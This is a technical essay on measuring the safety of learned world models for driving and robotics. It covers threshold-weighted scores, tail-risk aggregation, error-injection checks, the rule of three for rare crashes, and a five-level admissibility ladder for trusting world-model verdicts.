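Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, found a way to emphasise extreme outcomes with a score that stays proper. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) is

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

For the crossing, let $y$ be the speed at which the car would hit someone if it didn't brake, or 0 if nobody steps out. $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that this speed is at most $z$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. For every possible speed $z$, the score takes the squared error of the predicted probability that the impact will be faster than $z$. The weight on each error depends on $z$ but not on $y$, so exaggerating the risk brings no advantage.

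If the team sets the weight to 1 above 30 km/h and 0 below, the score ignores low-speed bumps but still penalises predicting a fast impact on an uneventful approach. *Weighted scoringRules (2023)* describes a smooth alternative that emphasises high values without ignoring everything below a threshold.

To apply the score to a video generator, the team can generate $M$ futures for each approach and work out the impact speed $x_i$ in each. As *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) explains, a threshold weight amounts to replacing every value below the threshold with the threshold itself. The team therefore raises all speeds below 30 to 30, including the real one, and calculates

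$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

The second term offsets MSE's penalty on models that generate varied futures. The table compares three forecasts when the true risk is 10% and any impact would be at 50 km/h. The last column gives the average harm if the car brakes whenever the predicted risk is above 2%.

| Forecast | Squared error, crashes only | Squared error, all approaches | twCRPS above 30 km/h | Harm after acting |
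|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a crash | 0 | 0.90 | 18 | 1 |
| 10% chance of a crash | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Never a crash | 1 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 5 |

The twCRPS ranks the three forecasts correctly, but it barely separates the calibrated forecast from the one that never predicts a crash. The harm after acting differs between those two by a factor of five. It is also a proper score, because any utility function gives one if the decision-maker takes the best action for each forecast, as Lerch and colleagues note. But it doesn't separate "always a crash" from the calibrated forecast, because both lead to braking, which is the right action here. Their scores would differ only on approaches with a risk below 2%, where the "always a crash" forecast would keep stopping the car. It is therefore better to use both the twCRPS and the harm after acting than either alone.

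Lerch and colleagues found that threshold-weighted scores often detect differences between forecasts no better than unweighted scores do. And if no case in the test passes the threshold, the forecast that gave extreme outcomes the least probability scores best. When the true risk of a crash is 1% per approach, 37% of tests with 100 approaches contain no crash, and in those tests the model that never predicts one scores best.

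### Mean, worst case, tail average or gate

Suppose two models each control the car for 1,000 approaches. With Model A, the car brakes late for ten pedestrians and hits each at 30 km/h. With Model B, it hits one pedestrian at 50 km/h and brakes needlessly 300 times. The first three rows below count only harm beyond what a perfect model would have caused.

The tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean harm over a chosen share of cases, here the worst 1%. The gates multiply a progress score by 0 if the result is unacceptable. The progress score is 0.9 for a needless stop and 1 for an ordinary approach.

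| Way of combining | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 0.30 | 0.35 | A |
| Worst harm | 30 | 49 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 30 | 5.8 | B |
| Gate on each approach, then the mean | 0.990 | 0.969 | A |
| Gate on the whole test (at most two collisions) | 0 | 0.969 | B |

Three of the five methods favour the model that hit ten people. The mean does so because 300 needless stops outweigh the difference in collisions. The worst case does so because it counts only the fastest impact. The gate on each approach does so because the final averaging lets progress make up for collisions, a weakness it shares with NAVSIM's gate.

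CVaR depends on the share of worst approaches it averages. If it covers only the worst approach, it equals the worst case and favours Model A. It favours Model B from the worst 2 to the worst 251 approaches, and Model A again beyond 252. CVaR also uses very few cases, so one more collision at 50 km/h would nearly double Model B's value, from 5.8 to 10.6.

The harm function affects the comparison too. Under the injury model that EPSM uses, a 40-year-old has a 34% chance of death or serious injury at 30 km/h and an 80% chance at 50 km/h. Model A's collisions would then kill or seriously injure 3.4 people on average, compared with 0.8 for Model B's.

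A reasonable choice for the crossing is to reject any model whose collision rate over the whole test exceeds a limit, rank the rest by CVaR, and report mean harm as well. The team should set the limit and the share of worst cases that CVaR averages before seeing any results, because otherwise it could pick settings that favour its own model.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The main objection to safety-weighted metrics is that, like weighted training losses, they cover only the hazards someone thought of. A model could even improve its score for pedestrians by predicting a ladder in the road less accurately. A fixed list of weights is also poorly suited to situations where sensors degrade, assumptions fail or rare events coincide. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety engineers must consider what could happen in these situations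 too.

The usual reply is to keep a general error score beside the weighted one. This can catch problems like one in the 2024 racing-car study, where an evaluator used the brightness of the pixels around the car to determine whether it was on the track. Some forecasters inverted the image's colours, which would have turned a dark track light and caused the evaluator to give wrong results, so Mao and colleagues added a check for inversion. A team that hadn't noticed the problem would still have seen it in the MSE, because an inverted image is wrong almost everywhere.

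The reply works less well for small objects such as a distant ladder, which barely affect the MSE. Defining the safety-relevant variable as "anything solid in the car's lane" instead of "a pedestrian in the car's lane" would help, because it covers the ladder even if nobody anticipated one. The team can also record the largest error in any small window of each frame alongside the frame's average error, and have someone look at the worst examples.

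The general score should stay separate from the weighted one. If the team adds them together, a sharper background can make up for a missing pedestrian, which is the problem the weights were meant to solve. The team could instead rank models by the weighted score and investigate any model whose general error is clearly higher than that of the model it would replace.

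## How can a safety metric be checked before it is trusted?

A safety-weighted metric can be trusted only if models that score better on it cause less harm. A team can test this in four ways. It can add known errors to predictions and check whether the score gets worse as the errors become more harmful. It can compare the metric's ranking of models with how much harm they cause when they control a car or robot. It can train or select models with the metric and check whether harm still falls. Finally, it can repeat these tests on actions and scenes that were missing from the training data.

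### Injecting known errors

The easiest check doesn't need a trained world model. The team changes one thing in a recording and scores the result as if a model had predicted it. A simulator then calculates how much harm the change would cause.

Suppose the dashcam car is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes when the predicted distance to a pedestrian in its lane falls to 15 metres, which is just enough to stop. Harm is the impact speed in km/h, plus 1 for a hard stop. The simple metric tested in the table is the largest position error among objects that appear in both the real and the predicted scene.

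| Injected error | Extra harm | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deleted | 49 | 0 m |
| Pedestrian 3 m too far away | 18 | 3.0 m |
| Pedestrian shown 0.2 seconds late | 17 | 2.8 m |
| Pedestrian 3 m too near | 0 | 3.0 m |
| Parked car beside the road deleted | 0 | 0 m |

The metric does not penalise the most harmful error, and it scores a harmless one as worse than the delay. To fix it, the team would have to penalise missing objects and account for the direction of each error.

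The harmless changes matter because a metric that reacted strongly to everything would pass a test containing only dangerous errors. The team should also vary the size of each error. In this example, placing the pedestrian up to 1.2 metres too far away causes no extra harm, but at 2 metres the car hits them at 12 km/h. A good metric would rise sharply between those two distances.

The simulator should not share its formulas with the metric. If both use the same braking equation, the metric will pass the check even if the equation is wrong. Injected errors are also simpler than a trained model's own mistakes, which may blur the pedestrian and slow the car at the same time.

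In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea to test seven world models, but changed the scene instead of the prediction. In a robot simulator, they moved, rotated or resized one object and looked for small changes that made a policy succeed much less often. They chose 60 pairs of nearby scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured the differences with new random seeds, so that lucky runs during the search would not exaggerate them.

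When the same policies acted inside the world models, the models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one task, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Chance can't explain this, because rerunning the simulator reproduced the direction of the change in at least 95% of cases. A team that relied on these world models would expect its robot to succeed in scenes where it fails.

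### Comparing the ranking with outcomes

Injecting errors shows how a metric responds, but not whether the models it ranks higher do less harm in use. To test that, a team has to let several models control the same car or robot and compare the results with the metric's ranking. Schreier and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both tested detection scores against crashes this way.

For world models, the closest evidence comes from studies that use them to test robot policies. A policy acts inside the world model, and a judge (usually a vision-language model) decides from the generated video whether the policy completed the task. The researchers then compare the policy's success rate in the world model with its real success rate.

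Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *WorldGym* that success rates in their world model correlated highly with real ones, and that the model preserved the ranking of policies across different versions, sizes and stages of training. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeated part of that test with other world models, describes the set-up as three policies attempting 17 tasks from ten starting images each. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, results for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard.

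*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on four tasks. Its world model predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions, because many policies need both to choose their next action. Over the 12 policy-task pairs, success rates in ProWorld correlated at 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. The real rates come from 200 trials, or about 17 per pair, so each could be off by as much as 24 percentage points.

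A correlation can be high even when the predictions are consistently too optimistic. Before ProWorld trained on failed attempts, the line that best fitted its results was

$$\text{predicted} = 0.76 \times \text{real} + 18.4$$

in percentage points. According to this line, a policy that never succeeded on the real robot would appear to succeed 18% of the time. Adding failures to the training data reduced this to 11%, but the correlation barely changed, rising from 0.93 to 0.95. A team should therefore report the gap between predicted and real rates too, especially for the worst policies.

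*DreamTrue* (2026) found the same pattern in other world models, which tended to turn failed grasps into successful ones. Its own training method cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. World models can also underestimate good policies. In a test with eight policies, one world model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

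WorldFailBench reports much lower correlations than ProWorld. The best of its seven world models had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's success rates, and the worst had −0.307. Rerunning the simulator gave 0.942. Part of the difference from ProWorld is probably due to how the correlation is calculated. WorldFailBench compares five policies within each task and then averages over tasks. ProWorld pools all the tasks, so a world model can raise its correlation by predicting that some tasks are harder than others. A team choosing a policy for one task needs the correlation within that task.

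### What these rankings leave open about harm

These studies show that some world models can predict which policies will complete more tasks, but the studies don't count injuries, collisions or damage. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists a policy's risk profile among the things a world model should preserve, but its central measure is the correlation between success rates.

The failures in ProWorld's training data were also mild. Wang and colleagues replayed successful grasps in a simulator with the arm slightly out of place, and kept the runs in which the object rose by less than a threshold of at most 5 centimetres. A model can learn from these runs that a banana stays on the table when the gripper misses it, but they contain little evidence about what happens when an arm hits a person.

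In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a model good enough for a task may not be good enough for safety, because two situations can match in everything needed to predict reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

The WorldFailBench results suggest that this is a practical problem. The world model with the correlation of 0.597 for success had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage at which different policies failed, compared with 0.903 for a rerun of the simulator. In a task that required arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A missed grasp usually leaves an object where it was, while a failure during placing may drop it on someone's hand. A world model can therefore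 be wrong about how much harm failures would cause even if it predicts roughly the right number of them.

It helps to count harm separately from success. *When World Models Lie* (2026) sorts test runs into successes, safety violations and runs that end without either, so a robot that stops early counts as neither successful nor dangerous. Counting harm is hard inside a world model. Wang, Deng and colleagues surveyed 200 papers and found that only 6 of 163 implementations let a tester look up an object's state or a physical parameter during a run. With the rest, testers have to estimate distances and impact speeds from the generated images and then check those estimates too.

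### How many clean runs are enough?

Serious harm is rare, so it takes far more runs to measure than success does. Suppose a car has a probability $p$ of crashing in each run and completes $n$ independent runs without a crash. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

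For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three says that if no crash occurs in n runs, the true crash rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a crash. Even if nobody had come to harm in ProWorld's 200 real trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.5% per trial.

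One crash raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs, and two raise it to about 6,300. The team has to choose the number of runs in advance, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they can keep testing until the record looks good enough.

A safe car can easily fail this test. If its true crash rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a crash. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a true crash rate of about 1 in 13,000.

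Checking a metric is harder still, because the team has to find out which of two models is more dangerous. If one model crashes once in 1,000 runs and the other twice, the team needs about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few robotics laboratories could do that many runs with physical robots.

The rule also assumes the runs are independent. A team might reach 3,000 runs by testing 60 scenes with 50 small variations each. If all the variations of a scene nearly always end the same way, the test provides little more information than 60 runs, which would only show the rate is below 5%.

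Clean runs inside a world model are weaker evidence, because the model may fail to show crashes that would really happen. If it shows only a share $s$ of them, the probability of seeing a crash in each run is $sp$, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}$$

Starting half a second before real collisions, Vista generated a crash in only 9% of scenes. If $s$ were 0.09 in general, 3,000 clean runs inside Vista would show only that the real crash rate was below 1.1%. Showing that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 33,000 clean runs. The team can measure $s$ only with recordings of real or staged accidents.

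Staging dangerous situations can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose someone steps into the road in 1 of every 100 approaches to a crossing, and the car can hit someone only when this happens. To keep the overall rate below 1 hit in 1,000 approaches, the car must hit fewer than 1 in 10 of the people who step out. About 30 staged runs without a hit are enough to show this. But the result holds only if the 1 in 100 figure is right and the staged pedestrians behave like real ones. It also doesn't cover any other kind of crash.

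### Selecting and training against the metric

A metric that agrees with outcomes at first may stop agreeing once people use it to choose or train models. The more candidates they compare, the more likely they are to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the metric, much as a planner can find the mistakes in a world model.

A team can check a safety metric by using it to pick the best of 1, 10 and 100 candidate models, then measuring the harm each pick causes in a separate closed-loop test. Harm should fall as the number of candidates rises. If the score keeps improving after harm stops falling, the team can't rely on the metric beyond that number of candidates.

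The same test works for training. In Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments, a moderate weight on the ball improved DreamerV3's results, but a weight ten times as large made them worse. A stricter version would search for a model that keeps its good score while causing more harm, as Lambert and colleagues searched for a model that kept its high likelihood while earning less reward.

*WorldArena 2.0* fitted a world model and a reward model to data from a simulator, froze both, trained policies inside the world model, and then tested them in the original simulator. The trained policies did better there than the policy they started from, so training in an imperfect world model can bring real improvements. But the improvements were in task success, and the policies might have become rougher at the same time. A stronger test uses a physical robot arm, as *World-Gymnast* (2026) did with a policy trained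 by reinforcement learning in a world model.

*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, points out that a planner's success rate depends on both the world model's accuracy and how well the planner exploits the model's errors. Testing a fixed policy first, then one trained against the model, would help separate the two effects.

The final test should also be independent of the training. If the same segmentation program provides the training masks and scores the predictions, a pedestrian it fails to outline will be missing from both the masks and the scoring, and the metric will show no error.

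### Actions and scenes missing from the training data

A metric or world model may pass every test on familiar policies and still fail on a new policy. For example, driving data rarely show a car holding its speed towards a pedestrian, but a planner needs to predict what would happen in that case when it decides whether to brake.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, the first version of the WorldGym paper, tested how much unfamiliar actions matter. They used OpenVLA, a policy that had helped collect the world model's training data, and then added random noise to its actions. The table compares success rates in the original simulator and the world model. The first row averages four groups of tasks.

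| Policy | Success in the simulator | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise level 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues note that the world model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it gave the least noisy one a higher success rate (50%) than the original policy (42%), which actually succeeded about seven times as often. The difference between the two estimates is small enough to be chance, but the 41-point overestimate for the noisy policy is much harder to dismiss.

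The judge, GPT-4o, may have contributed to these false successes. When Quevedo and colleagues checked it on videos from the simulator and real robots, it rarely mistook a failure for a success, but they did not check it on generated videos. Mao and colleagues found that an evaluator can be far less accurate on generated images.

*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the model. A team can check for this by withholding a whole category of data, such as wet roads or emergency stops, while developing the metric and the world model, and then testing them on that category.

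Testing one category of change isn't enough. In WorldFailBench, a world model called Ctrl-World correctly predicted the direction of the change in success for 76% of changes in an object's size but only 36% of changes in its orientation. Another, GE-Sim, was correct for 42% of size changes and 59% of orientation changes. A team that tested only one of these categories would have preferred the model that was worse on the other.

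### The Munich admissibility ladder

In July 2026, a team at the Technical University of Munich combined several of these checks into a standard for world models that people use to test policies. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that engineers can validate an ordinary simulator against physics, while a learned world model is itself untested. They adapt the procedures that engineers use to approve simulators for safety-critical work. The result is a ladder with five levels, and a world model has to satisfy each level before it can reach the next:

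- **L0, generation quality:** The videos look realistic and hold together over time. Scores such as FVD are sufficient here, but this level supports no conclusions about a policy.
- **L1, action-robust:** Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures. The evidence is that generated videos follow the commands given to the model.
- **L2, envelope-declared:** The developers state the conditions and the length of rollout for which the model is valid, and check its reactions there against real behaviour. The model must also detect and refuse inputs outside those limits.
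- **L3, failure-attributable:** Testers can tell whether a failure came from the world model or from the policy. This requires data on real failures, such as records of human drivers taking over from an automated car.
- **L4, verdict-transfer-validated:** Within the stated limits, results in the world model correlate with real results. Only then do they count as evidence in a safety case.

L4 is the outcome check, and L2 includes much of the coverage check. For L4, Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym's comparison of success rates as suitable. This comparison is too weak for safety, because predictions can correlate highly with real results and still be too high by a constant amount, as ProWorld's were, and because success rates don't measure harm. A stricter L4 would require the predicted rate of harm to match the real one, with enough runs to satisfy the rule of three.

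The ladder also tests only the simulator. A team that reaches L4 still has to choose a metric to score what happens in the simulation, and run separate injection and optimisation checks on that metric.

### Vista and Epona on the lower levels

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They used 400 clips from nuScenes, spread evenly over eight manoeuvres such as curving left or stopping. Each model received a commanded path and generated a video. A separate network then estimated the car's manoeuvre and path from the video.

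They checked this network first. On real clips, its estimated paths were off by an average of 0.77 metres. Their scoring program also exactly reproduced a published result for Vista.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest rollout with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

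The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of an American traffic lane. Choosing manoeuvres at random would give a share of 0.125, so both models respond to commands and pass L1. Vista has the better FVD, but Epona follows commands more often and for twice as long. The difference in FVD is small, but Vista also scores better on a variant of FVD that is more sensitive to faults in motion, with 51.6 against Epona's 86.1.

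Comparing two models can show that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. Vista and Epona also differ in design, size and training data, so we can't tell from this test what caused the reversal. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Oefinger and colleagues scored existing Vista videos but generated the Epona videos themselves, using a program that converted the commands to Epona's format.

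Neither model has completed L2. The test compared the generated paths with the commands, not with how a real car would have moved, and it didn't check whether either model recognises unfamiliar inputs. A model can follow a command and still generate unrealistic motion, as Epona's poor result for tyre grip in the VehDyn benchmark shows.

The time limits are also averages, so some clips left the lane sooner. Even if every clip lasted that long, Vista's 1.6 seconds would be too short to simulate an emergency stop from 50 km/h, which takes about two seconds at full braking. Epona's 3.2 seconds is long enough, but both models follow starting and stopping manoeuvres poorly.
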